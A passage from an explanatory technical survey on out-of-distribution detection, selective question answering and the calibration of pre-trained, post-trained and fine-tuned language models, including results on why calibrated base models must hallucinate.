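Until 2023, researchers usually fine-tuned a model on the familiar data before using it as a detector. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, skipped this step and measured distances in the embeddings of pre-trained RoBERTa. They still needed familiar texts to measure distances from.

The experiment used 20NewsGroups, a collection of online discussion posts, as the familiar data and tested detection of texts from seven other datasets. FPR95 was 0% for six of the seven and between 1% and 2% for the seventh. The table compares the pre-trained model with one fine-tuned in the standard way, using the Mahalanobis distance for both.

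| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | FPR95, pre-trained | FPR95, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20NewsGroups | RTE (sentence pairs) | 0% | 28.5% |
| 20NewsGroups | IMDB (film reviews) | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| IMDB | SST-2 (shorter film reviews) | 0.4% | 61.8% |
| Some categories of news | Other categories from the same source | 93.9% | 46.7% |

The best of their three ways of fine-tuning still had an FPR95 of 24.8% on the first pair.

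In the pre-trained model, the embeddings of each dataset form a cluster, so texts from different datasets are far apart. Fine-tuning splits the training dataset's cluster into one cluster per label, and unfamiliar texts end up between them. Detection therefore gets worse as fine-tuning proceeds. With one method, the AUROC for 20NewsGroups against RTE was 0.955 after one pass through the training data and 0.919 after ten. But fine-tuning helped in the last row of the table, where all the articles came from one source and their embeddings overlapped until the model learned to separate the categories.

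A pre-trained model cannot replace the classifier, since without further training its accuracy on 20NewsGroups posts is about 5%, which is chance level. Uppaal and colleagues tried training only a final layer on top of the unchanged embeddings, but accuracy reached 61%, compared with 86% when they trained the whole network. They suggest stopping fine-tuning early as a compromise. An operator with enough computing power could also keep both the fine-tuned and pre-trained models, and use the pre-trained one only as a detector.

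The "near perfect" detection in the paper's subtitle was achieved on a fairly easy test. Arora and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts to tell their own datasets apart, and it reached an AUROC of at least 0.967 on all 12 pairs that differed in topic or style. Unlike the pre-trained detector, that classifier had seen examples from both datasets in each pair, but the result suggests that such datasets differ in obvious ways.

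Accurate detection can also be of little use. IMDB and SST-2 both consist of film reviews, and Arora and colleagues' IMDB classifier labelled 89% of the SST-2 reviews correctly. A system that refused to answer whenever the pre-trained detector flagged a review would reject almost all of the SST-2 reviews. Uppaal and colleagues acknowledge that their method is more conservative than selective prediction, but think this is reasonable in high-risk settings, where an expert can look at the unusual cases.

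### What the scores measure

Li and colleagues argue that neither main detector estimates what it is supposed to. Confidence reflects how sure a classifier is about which of its labels fits, and distance reflects how unusual the input's embedding is. Neither is necessarily related to where the input came from.

Most of their evidence comes from images. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of only 0.54, because the training task had not required the network to learn how dogs differ from cats. A better distance formula cannot recover a difference that the embeddings leave out. Larger networks with broader pre-training miss fewer such differences, but even the largest one they tested, pre-trained on internet-scale data, could not fully separate ImageNet from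 a similar set of new objects.

More training data does not solve the problem either. Researchers compute epistemic uncertainty from doubt about the model's parameters, and it shrinks towards zero as the model sees more familiar examples, even though unfamiliar inputs can still occur. In an experiment with three kinds of object, detection based on this uncertainty got worse as the training set grew. Young's distinction, described earlier, applies here because more data from one source cannot remove uncertainty about another.

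A score based on the probability of the text, like the GPT-2 detector, seems closer to what is needed. But by Bayes' rule, the probability that x is unfamiliar depends on a ratio,

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

and the detector only estimates the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar data from a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar data from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A value of −3 is very improbable under the familiar curve, so the detector flags it. But it is about 3,000 times less probable under the unfamiliar curve, so it is almost certainly familiar. (Language models have a further weakness. Arora and colleagues found that repetition makes a text much more probable to them, so repetitive texts slip through.)

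*Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) proposes a practical way to estimate the ratio. The numerator comes from the original model, pre-trained on text of every kind, and the denominator comes from a model fine-tuned on the familiar texts. The method needs no additional training, and the paper reports strong detection in a range of settings. It also uses the ratio to choose whether a specialised or general model answers a question. The quality of the estimate depends on whether the unfamiliar texts resemble the general pre-training text.

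Selective prediction and detecting unfamiliar inputs also differ in which methods do well. In *probly* (November 2026), Hofman, Damke and colleagues compared many uncertainty methods on ImageNet. A single ordinary network was highly competitive at selective prediction, but several methods, including an ensemble, clearly beat it at detecting pictures very unlike the training data.

### Detecting unfamiliar questions or predicting errors

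In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) compared two ways for a system to decide which questions to answer, by detecting unfamiliar questions or by predicting its own errors. They fine-tuned BERT on SQuAD, in which each question comes with a Wikipedia passage and the answer is a phrase from that passage. Each test used equal numbers of SQuAD questions and questions from one of five other datasets, built from news, web snippets, trivia and search queries.

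BERT answered about 81% of SQuAD questions correctly. On the other datasets, its accuracy ranged from 18% to 48%. Its confidence was lower there too, but not by enough to match the drop in accuracy. At a confidence of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time elsewhere.

This mismatch spoils the ranking. On questions from a single source, BERT's top probability worked about as well as anything else they tried. But in a mixture, an answer with a confidence of 0.6 from SQuAD is much more reliable than one with the same confidence from another dataset, and a single threshold treats them alike. So the system answered too many of the unfamiliar questions. (The underconfidence on SQuAD came from the scoring, which accepts several phrasings of an answer although BERT learned from only one. With a single accepted phrasing, BERT was well calibrated on SQuAD and still overconfident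 elsewhere.)

To correct this, Kamath and colleagues trained a second, small model, called a calibrator, to predict whether BERT's answer is right. The calibrator was a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, and its seven inputs were the length of the passage, the length of the answer, and BERT's five highest probabilities. Half of its 3,200 training examples came from SQuAD and half from one of five other datasets, while the test included a different one of the five. They averaged the results over all 20 such pairs of training and test datasets.

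They then trained an outlier detector with the same kind of model, seven inputs and examples. The only difference was that it learned to predict whether a question came from SQuAD. The system answered the questions that the detector rated most likely to have come from SQuAD.

| Score for deciding what to answer | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier detector | 37.9% | 14.3% |
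| BERT's top probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and another dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of BERT's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The outlier detector did worse than BERT's own probability, and a better detector would not have helped much. With one that separated SQuAD from the other datasets perfectly but had no information about difficulty, the system would answer all the SQuAD questions, with 81% accuracy, and could add only a few others before accuracy fell below 80%. Its coverage would be about 51%, still less than the calibrator's. It could never reach 90% accuracy, because it could not identify the wrong SQuAD answers. It would also reject questions from other datasets that BERT could answer. At 80% accuracy, 32% of the questions the calibrator accepted came from the unfamiliar dataset, and BERT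 answered 60% of those correctly.

Information about the source is still useful as one of the calibrator's inputs. When Kamath and colleagues removed passage length, coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%. They say length helps because long passages contain more possible answers and because length differs a lot between datasets. Removing BERT's probabilities instead reduced coverage much more, to 24.6%.

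The calibrator's performance also depends on which unfamiliar data it is trained on. Examples from TriviaQA helped most on SearchQA, and vice versa, since both use web snippets. No dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. If developers had examples from the real test source, training BERT on them and using its top probability as the confidence score worked better than training a calibrator.

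### Is there a boundary to detect?

The IMDB and SST-2 experiment supports the earlier objection from *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* that detection assumes a sharp line between domains, because whether short film reviews are a new domain for a model trained on long ones depends on how "domain" is defined. The problem is worse for large language models. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes that they learn from such broad collections of web text that the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar has become blurry. Researchers often avoid this problem by defining "familiar" relative to the data for one task, as Uppaal and colleagues do, and ignoring the pre-training data.

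Calibration needs no such boundary, but it is always relative to some population of inputs, and good calibration on one population doesn't guarantee good calibration on another. The source of the objection itself found higher calibration error on every new domain it tested. Recalibration can't fix this. Kamath and colleagues found accuracies of 80% and 45% at the same confidence of 0.6, and any function of confidence alone maps 0.6 to a single number, which can't match both. To do better, a system needs some information about where the input came from.

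In *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, Schmaltz (2026) used two language models, Phi-3.5 and Mixtral, to classify film reviews as favourable or not. He fitted temperature scaling on film reviews and accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. He then applied the same temperature and threshold to social media posts.

| Model and method | Film reviews: share accepted | Film reviews: accuracy | Posts: share accepted | Posts: accuracy |
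|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5, temperature scaling | 90% | 95% | 79% | 84% |
| Mixtral, temperature scaling | 98% | 94% | 90% | 71% |
| Phi-3.5, with distance | 68% | 99% | 1% | 100% |
| Mixtral, with distance | 74% | 99% | 2% | 95% |

Accuracy on film reviews was close to the 95% implied by the threshold. It was far lower on posts, and nearly all of Mixtral's mistakes there were favourable posts that it labelled unfavourable.

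The last two rows use Schmaltz's replacement for the softmax, which adds distance to the calculation:

p_k = (2 + q)^(d·z_k) / [(2 + q)^(d·z₁) + … + (2 + q)^(d·z_K)]

The z's are the logits. The number q is how many training examples in a row, starting with the nearest to the new text, the model labelled correctly and with the same label it gives the new text. The number d falls from 1 for a text very close to the training data to 0 for one farther away than any labelled example. With two labels, logits that differ by 2 and q = 10, the confidence is 0.99 at d = 1 and 0.92 at d = 0.5. At d = 0 it is 0.5, whatever the logits.

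This makes the system much safer on posts, but it rejects about 98% or more of them, including many that Phi-3.5 would have labelled correctly. A plain restaurant review that is far from all film reviews would also get a confidence of 0.5, even if the classifier is right about nearly all such reviews. Schmaltz recognises that no method can stay calibrated under every change in the data. Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with a refusal.

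### Adding an "unfamiliar" label

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, try to combine the classifier's confidence and the input's unfamiliarity in one set of probabilities. They find three faults in the common practice of running a detector first and classifying only the inputs that pass. The decision to reject ignores the classifier's confidence, so the system may reject inputs that are easy to classify. The system treats each input as either certainly familiar or certainly unfamiliar, which leaves no probability to calibrate. And if the detector's distance score is poorly scaled, for example because it grows too slowly, nothing corrects it.

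Their method gives the classifier one more label, "unfamiliar", without using any unfamiliar data:

1. Take a fresh set of labelled examples from the familiar domain and calculate each one's distance score.
2. Find the score that only 5% of the examples exceed, and change the label of those 5% to "unfamiliar".
3. Fit a curve that converts the distance score into a logit for the new label, choosing the curve that gives the lowest log loss on the relabelled examples.
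4. For each new input, apply the softmax to the original logits and the new one together.

Suppose the film-review classifier's logits are 3 for "favourable" and 0 for "unfavourable". If the distance score converts to a logit of 1, the probabilities are 0.84 for favourable, 0.04 for unfavourable and 0.11 for unfamiliar. If it converts to 5, they are 0.12, 0.01 and 0.88. Before rounding, the ratio between the two original labels is about 20 to 1 in both cases, so a user can still see that the classifier would strongly prefer "favourable" if the distance score were ignored.

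The four cases from the start of this section therefore get different probabilities. An easy film review might get 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and a hard one 0.4, 0.6 and 0. An easy restaurant review might get 0.1, 0 and 0.9, and a hard one 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9.

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz tested the method on ImageNet pictures, not text, using four distance or confidence scores. Compared with detecting first and classifying second, it mostly lowered both the error rate (by up to 7.4 percentage points) and ECE (by up to 5.3) on pictures of new kinds of object. On distorted pictures and drawings of familiar objects, it sometimes made both slightly worse. The method did not compensate for a poor score. With the nearest-neighbour distance, the system still gave an ordinary label to more than half of the pictures in iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals.

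The second step is weak because the examples that stand in for unfamiliar inputs all come from the familiar domain. Li and colleagues tested a related method that trains the extra label on real outliers, and found that even this works only when those outliers resemble the unfamiliar inputs the model receives later. They trained a network with keyboards and porcupines as familiar classes and cups and skyscrapers as outliers. It classified bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are more closely related to the familiar classes.

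## Why pre-training tends to produce calibrated probabilities

Base models are often calibrated, meaning that their confidence in whole answers matches their accuracy, even though pre-training only trains them to assign high probability to the next token of real text. A theorem explains part of this, and the rest of the explanation is still conjecture.

### A correction that training should already have found

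Log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, so a model with the lowest possible loss would output the true probabilities, which are calibrated. No real model reaches that loss, so this explains little about why pre-trained models tend to be calibrated. The image classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested were also trained to minimise log loss, and many were badly overconfident.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, start from a weaker condition, local optimality, which requires only that no simple adjustment of the model's outputs would lower the loss by much. They prove that a model that meets this condition is close to calibrated, and that a nearly calibrated model nearly meets it.

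Nakkiran and colleagues carry the idea over to language models. In their example, a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 0.7. A simple correction would lower the confidence to 0.6 in all these cases and raise the other answers in proportion, from a total of 0.3 to 0.4. When the model's answer is right, the correction increases the log loss by ln(0.7/0.6) = 0.154. When another answer is right, it reduces the loss by ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.288. The average change is

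0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 = −0.023

so the correction lowers the loss. If it was easy to learn, pre-training should already have made it.

The same reasoning works for any confidence c and accuracy a. Multiply the probability of the model's answer by e^t, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The average loss changes by

ln(1 − c + c·e^t) − a·t

The slope of this expression at t = 0 is c − a. If the model is overconfident, the slope is positive, so a small negative t lowers the loss. If the model is underconfident, the slope is negative, so a small positive t lowers the loss. If c = a, the slope is zero, and because the curve bends upwards everywhere, no value of t lowers the loss.

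The same reasoning applies to every level of confidence at once. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no remapping of its confidences would lower its log loss on those questions.

(The incentive fades quickly as the error shrinks. At a confidence of 0.7, correcting a gap of 10 points lowers the loss by 0.023, but correcting a gap of 1 point lowers it by only about 0.0002. Small errors may therefore survive training.)

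### What is proved and what is assumed

The equivalence alone does not show that pre-training produces calibrated models. Nakkiran and colleagues' argument for that claim has three steps, and they fully prove only the last.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| If a model can predict its own distribution of answers before it writes, corrections to its confidence are easy to learn | Proof of a weaker claim, that the corrections are easy to represent |
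| If a correction is easy to learn and lowers the loss, pre-training has already made it | Assumption, with a proof of a similar claim for simpler training |
| If no correction to its confidence lowers the loss, the model is calibrated | Proof |

The condition in the first row is there because a language model writes one token at a time. A classifier has one number for "Paris" and can simply lower it. A language model that needs to lower the probability of every answer meaning Paris has to start with its first token, which might be "Paris", "It's" or "The". It therefore needs to estimate, for each possible first token, how likely the finished answer is to mean Paris. Call this probability g. The correction multiplies each token's probability by

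1 + (e^t − 1)·g

and then rescales. Lowering a confidence of 0.7 to 0.6 takes e^t = 0.643. The token "Paris", with g = 1, gets a factor of 0.643. The token "It's" might lead to Paris 70% of the time and gets 0.75, while "Lyon", with g = 0, keeps a factor of 1. The arithmetic is trivial once the model has g, so everything depends on whether it can work out g in advance. It doesn't need to know which answer is correct, only what it is itself likely to answer.

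The assumption in the second row seems reasonable for language models because developers monitor the loss on held-out text and stop training before it starts to rise. Developers of image classifiers care more about the error rate, and often keep training while the held-out loss gets worse. Nakkiran and colleagues think this is why some image classifiers are severely overconfident even though they are also trained with log loss.

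Strictly, the theory covers only questions from the distribution that the model trained on, and pre-training data is much broader than a test set on a single subject such as school mathematics. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore also assume that the training text is so large and varied that a model behaves as if it had trained on each test set. They would not expect this to hold for TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions.

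The argument also covers only the model's confidence in its top answer. Calibrating the whole distribution would require the model to learn a far larger family of corrections, which would take an unrealistic amount of data.

### Early evidence from multiple-choice questions

Evidence that pre-trained models are calibrated came before an explanation of why. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested four Anthropic base models, with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, on all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large and diverse collection of tests, and on several other datasets. They labelled each answer option with a letter and took the model's probability for that letter as its confidence in the option.

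The largest model was well calibrated, even on logic questions that were hard for it. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included five solved examples. Across the tasks in BIG-Bench, however, accuracy and calibration showed no clear relation, so a model could be calibrated on a task that it did badly. The 52-billion-parameter model was also well calibrated on TruthfulQA. This is better than one would expect from the later theory, though showing the answer options may have helped.

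When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell sharply. The largest model chose that option too rarely, even with twenty solved examples in the prompt. Comparing the listed options is apparently easier than judging whether any of them is right.

They then asked the models to judge one proposed answer at a time, as true or false. The largest model was well calibrated when the proposed answers came from existing tests, except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. Judging its own answers was harder. Without examples in the prompt, P(True), the probability it gave to "true", was poorly calibrated and mostly stayed near 50%. With twenty examples, it became reasonably calibrated. The examples improved calibration much more than they improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own attempts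 before it judged one of them also helped, at least on short answers.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained the models to estimate, from the question alone, how likely they were to answer correctly. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share of correct ones as the target. On new trivia questions, the estimates were very well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. On other tasks, the estimates sometimes still ranked questions well but were poorly calibrated. On arithmetic, the AUROC was 0.93 but the Brier score was 0.194, which fell to 0.042 when the training included arithmetic. On LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of a passage, the estimates were so low throughout that their Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 from always stating 0.5.

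(They also looked briefly at a chat assistant made from these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. It was badly miscalibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely repaired it on three different tests.)

### Grouping answers by meaning

A lettered option is a single token, so these results concern next-token probabilities, which pre-training optimises directly. It would be more surprising for a model to be calibrated about the meaning of a freely worded answer. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this using semantic confidence, the share of sampled answers that have the most common meaning.

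The model generated 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, with five solved examples in the prompt. For factual questions, a second language model grouped equivalent answers, such as "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle". Mathematical answers could be grouped just by matching their final numbers or formulas.

They used up to 10,000 questions from each of four datasets: GSM8K (school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and SimpleQA (factual questions). SimpleQA's creators chose its questions because they were hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

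The models came mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in both base and post-trained versions. The prompts asked for a word or short phrase, a full sentence or, in mathematics, step-by-step reasoning before the answer. Together these gave over 650 evaluations, each scored with SmoothECE at a fixed width of 0.05.

The theory makes three predictions. Base models that answer straight away should be calibrated, whether they reply in a word or a sentence, because they can predict what they are likely to answer. Post-training may break this calibration, because reinforcement learning and preference training do not minimise log loss. Step-by-step reasoning may also break it, even in a base model, because the model often cannot predict its final answer before it has reasoned through the problem. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that earlier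 studies had made versions of these predictions, but they add one explanation for all three and a much larger test.

### Base models and post-trained models

Nearly all the base models that answered straight away were well calibrated on all four datasets. Calibration was about as good for full-sentence answers as for single-word answers, even though a sentence allows many more wordings of the same answer. Small models were also well calibrated, including some with fewer than a billion parameters, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Kadavath and colleagues had found that larger models were better calibrated on lettered options. The two results are compatible, because a small model may be poor at matching an answer to its letter and still have a sensible distribution over the answers themselves.

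Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. This comparison is loose, since developers change many things between a base model and its chat version. A closer comparison uses three related models: the base model Mistral-7B, a version further trained to imitate example responses, and a third also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model to make responses people preferred more probable relative to those they rejected.

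The version trained only on example responses stayed fairly well calibrated, like the base model, while the DPO version was clearly miscalibrated. The theory predicts this pattern, because training on example responses still minimises log loss and DPO does not. However, this evidence comes from one family of models, and the training data differed between the stages as well as the loss. Several later studies also find overconfidence after post-training, including *BaseCal* (2026), which reports it on TriviaQA for three model families.

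A base model's calibration also does not carry over to answers it did not produce. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used base Qwen3 models to rate the answers of their post-trained versions. These ratings did worse than measuring how often the post-trained model repeated its answer.

### Why reasoning makes base models underconfident

When base models reasoned step by step, they were poorly calibrated on mathematics and underconfident. The same models were calibrated on the same datasets when they answered immediately, so the subject itself was not the cause.

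Confidence measured by a vote among sampled answers can be too low when the model reasons before answering. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 60% chance of reaching the right number, and the failed attempts end at many different numbers. Among 50 attempts, about 30 will agree on the right number, and no wrong number will come close. The most common answer is then right on nearly every such problem, but its confidence is only 0.6. When the model answers without reasoning, a false belief about a capital city, for example, will make most of its samples repeat the same mistake, so a majority of 60% can easily be wrong.

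Pre-training does not raise the confidence of the majority answer from 0.6 towards 1, although this would lower the loss. To favour that answer from the first token on, the model would have to predict the conclusion of its reasoning before generating it, in which case it would hardly need the reasoning.

Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder competition problems. Tao et al. and Amit et al. found that reasoning improved calibration, but they did not measure confidence by a vote among samples.

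### A test with small adapters

According to the theory, a base model should be calibrated if it can easily learn to predict its own answers. That condition can be tested without knowing which answers are correct. Nakkiran and colleagues tested it on GSM8K with five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights that can be trained while the original weights stay fixed.

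The adapter had to read a question and immediately predict the model's final answer, with probabilities matching the answer frequencies in the model's own 50 samples. If the model reached 42 in 30 samples and 40 in the other 20, the adapted model should give 42 a probability of 0.6 and 40 a probability of 0.4, whatever the correct answer was. For models that reasoned before answering, the adapter had to predict the final answer without generating the reasoning. The measure of success was the gap between the adapter's loss on 2,000 held-out questions and the lowest possible loss.

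Across 15 cases, covering five models and three styles of answer, models were well calibrated where the adapter closely matched the model's own distribution. The adapter matched poorly, and calibration error was high, when models reasoned step by step and when the smallest model answered in sentences.

This supports the proposed mechanism, but the evidence is limited to 15 cases from one model family and one dataset. Much of the correlation could come from the difference between cases with and without reasoning. The smallest model's poor calibration on sentences is stronger evidence, because it fits the theory's prediction and involved no reasoning.

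### Calibrated on average, but perhaps not on each topic

A calibration result is an average over all the questions in a dataset, so a model that is well calibrated on TriviaQA as a whole may still be underconfident about geography and overconfident about opera.

Nakkiran and colleagues outline an extension of the theory in which a model is calibrated on two datasets at once if it can predict its own answers and identify which dataset a question belongs to. A correction such as lowering confidence on questions about opera reduces the loss just as a general correction does, and a language model can surely recognise a question about opera. This would explain why the same base models were calibrated on each of the four datasets.

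It is unknown how well this calibration holds on narrower topics. Correcting a model's probabilities on a topic reduces the training loss in proportion to the topic's share of the training text, so the reduction is tiny for a rare topic. A model may also be overconfident on groups of questions that have nothing in common that it could recognise. The four datasets are large and easy to tell apart, so good calibration on them is weak evidence of good calibration on a single medical speciality or a small country's history.

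### Why a calibrated base model makes false statements

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) shows that a well-calibrated base model must hallucinate. The paper considers arbitrary facts, which follow from no rule, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. It assumes that every statement in the training text is true, so any false statement must come from the model.

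The argument starts from a method for estimating how much a sample has missed, which goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The probability that the next fact will be new is roughly the share of the sample made up of facts that appear exactly once. If half of all lunch reports in the training text appear exactly once, about half of future lunch reports will be new. A calibrated model must therefore assign about half of its probability to lunch reports it has never seen. But it cannot distinguish the true unseen reports from the false ones, and there are far more false ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to them. As a result, about half of the lunch reports it generates will be false.

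Their simplest bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. "Miscalibration" has a special meaning here. It compares how often the model generates a piece of information with how often that information occurs in real text, and does not involve answers to questions.

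The third term is small for lunches, but for birthdays it is about 0.82, because each person has 364 wrong dates for one right date. This makes the bound uninformative for birthdays. The bound also assumes that the unseen statements are all equally likely to be true and, on average, equally common. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without the second assumption, the bound becomes uninformative once the training set is larger than roughly the number of unseen statements per fact. It also derives new bounds that complement the original ones.

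Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that receive a prompt and can answer "I don't know". They compare generating true statements with an easier task, which is sorting statements into true and false. Take a test set in which half of the statements are true and half are random errors, and count a statement as "true" if the model would generate it with more than a certain probability. Then

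error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − (valid statements / possible errors) − δ

For birthdays that the training text never mentions, the model can only guess which statements are true, so its error rate is about one half when sorting true statements from false ones and close to 1 when generating. If its probabilities separated true from false perfectly, the formula would allow an error rate of zero.

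The last term, δ, is a weak form of miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of real text and the share of the model's own output that lie above the probability threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is also the slope of the training loss as the probability of every statement above the threshold is scaled up. As with the model that was right 60% of the time at a confidence of 0.7, an easy correction would lower the loss if δ were large, so pre-training should leave it small.

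For arbitrary facts the new bound is much tighter. If 20% of the birthdays in 100 million training examples appear exactly once, a model with δ = 0 must be wrong at least 18% of the time. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, the *Nature* version) contrasts these one-off details with recurring patterns like grammar, which pre-training can learn without error.

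A finished product can still avoid false statements. A program that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database and otherwise answers "I don't know" never makes any, but it is not calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, because "I don't know" appears far more often in its answers than in real text. Miao and Kearns deliberately gave up some calibration by repeating selected training examples, and *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that this reduced false statements by up to 40%. Kalai and Vempala also find no statistical reason for the references to books and articles that models invent, since most real ones appear in the training text many times.

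Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, seem to argue the opposite, that confident false statements are a kind of miscalibration. The two views mostly concern different things. Suppose a base model knows nothing about a person's birthday and gives each date a probability of 1/365. Any date it writes is almost certainly wrong, which is Kalai and Vempala's point. But its low confidence is accurate, and anyone who samples 50 answers can see that confidence is low, because the most common date will usually appear only twice. Someone who reads a single answer sees only a definite date. When Kalai and colleagues asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the first author's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates. A model that gave the same wrong date every time would be miscalibrated in Hu and colleagues' sense, and nothing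 in the theory of pre-training requires that kind of error.

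## What fine-tuning for classification does to calibration, and how it is corrected

Fine-tuning a classifier minimises log loss, as pre-training does, but it uses perhaps a few thousand labelled examples, repeated several times, instead of a vast body of text. The fine-tuned model may therefore be less well calibrated than the base model. Most of the evidence dates from 2020 to 2023 and concerns models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which are tiny by today's standards. Developers still use several of the corrections from that period on much larger models.

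### BERT and RoBERTa against older models

In an early test, *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett) compared BERT and RoBERTa (110 million parameters each) with two older networks, Decomposable Attention (DA, 382,000 parameters) and ESIM (4 million). In the older networks, only the word vectors were pre-trained.

Each model was trained on one dataset, then tested on held-out examples from that dataset (in domain) and on a different dataset for the same task (out of domain). For inference between sentences, the models were trained on SNLI, which consists of image captions, and tested out of domain on MNLI, which covers many genres. For recognising paraphrases, they were trained on questions from Quora (QQP) and tested out of domain on tweets (TwitterPPDB). For the third task, choosing the most plausible of four continuations of a sentence, they were trained on SWAG and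 tested out of domain on HellaSWAG, a harder dataset designed to exploit the weaknesses of pre-trained models. The table gives ECE in percentage points, so 1.93 means 0.0193 on the scale used earlier.

| Test set | DA | ESIM | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in domain) | 1.02 | 1.33 | 2.54 | 1.93 | 91% |
| MNLI (out of domain) | 8.79 | 12.78 | 7.03 | 3.62 | 79% |
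| QQP (in domain) | 3.37 | 3.65 | 2.71 | 2.33 | 91% |
| TwitterPPDB (out of domain) | 9.79 | 8.38 | 8.51 | 9.55 | 87% |
| SWAG (in domain) | 5.98 | 7.01 | 2.49 | 1.76 | 82% |
| HellaSWAG (out of domain) | 40.37 | 19.57 | 12.62 | 11.93 | 42% |

In domain, both pre-trained models were within 3 points of perfect calibration. This was surprising because Guo and colleagues had found that larger and more accurate networks were worse calibrated. Out of domain, the pre-trained models were better calibrated than the older ones on MNLI and HellaSWAG, but not on tweets, where ESIM had the lowest calibration error. All four models were always worse calibrated out of domain than in domain.

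The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training, because the older networks also differ in size and design.

### Small datasets and long training

Kong, Jiang and colleagues found much worse in-domain calibration in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*. They trained BERT and a small convolutional network on about 7,000 posts from 15 online discussion groups. BERT was more accurate (87.4% against 83.9%), but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 9.5 points, against 4.0 for the convolutional network. Across their six datasets, BERT's ECE ranged from 6.7 to 11.6 points.

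The amount of training data probably explains part of the difference. SWAG has over 73,000 training examples, while Kong and colleagues' datasets had 7,000 to 23,000. In *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers*, Kim, Na and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa on 10% and on 100% of each of three datasets. With all the data, ECE fell from 4.1 to 2.4 on question types, from 7.4 to 4.1 on film reviews, and from 11.4 to 9.5 on discussion posts.

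A classifier can become overconfident because raising its confidence keeps lowering the training loss even after it has learned to label its training examples correctly. Raising the confidence in a correct label from 0.9 to 0.99, for example, lowers its log loss from 0.105 to 0.010. If the classifier makes almost no errors on the training set, almost nothing there penalises the extra confidence. It still makes errors on new text, where the same confidence is too high.

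Guo and colleagues saw this happen in an image network. Late in training, its log loss on test images rose while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%.

Chen and colleagues studied how calibration changes during fine-tuning by training T5 and RoBERTa on four tasks and varying six factors, including the number of training steps, the number of trainable parameters and model size. In what they call the under-fitted state, accuracy and confidence both rise, and expected calibration error (ECE) goes up or down depending on which rises faster. In the over-fitted state, accuracy levels off but confidence keeps rising, so ECE grows. Confidence in wrong answers rises throughout.

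They use these two states to explain why earlier studies had found larger models better calibrated. Those studies used BIG-Bench, where accuracy was far from its ceiling, so a larger model gained accuracy along with confidence. On questions from Yahoo, where accuracy had levelled off, a larger T5 mostly gained confidence, and its ECE went up. They also point out that the earlier studies hadn't measured confidence in wrong answers, which pre-training and larger size both increased.

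Desai and Durrett reported low in-domain calibration errors, which Chen and colleagues attribute to high accuracy combined with high confidence in every answer, right or wrong.

The first part of this explanation is convincing. It means that a low ECE after fine-tuning is a result for one dataset and training recipe, and might disappear with longer training. The arguments about wrong answers are weaker because they concern resolution more than calibration, as explained earlier.

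### Correcting the probabilities after training

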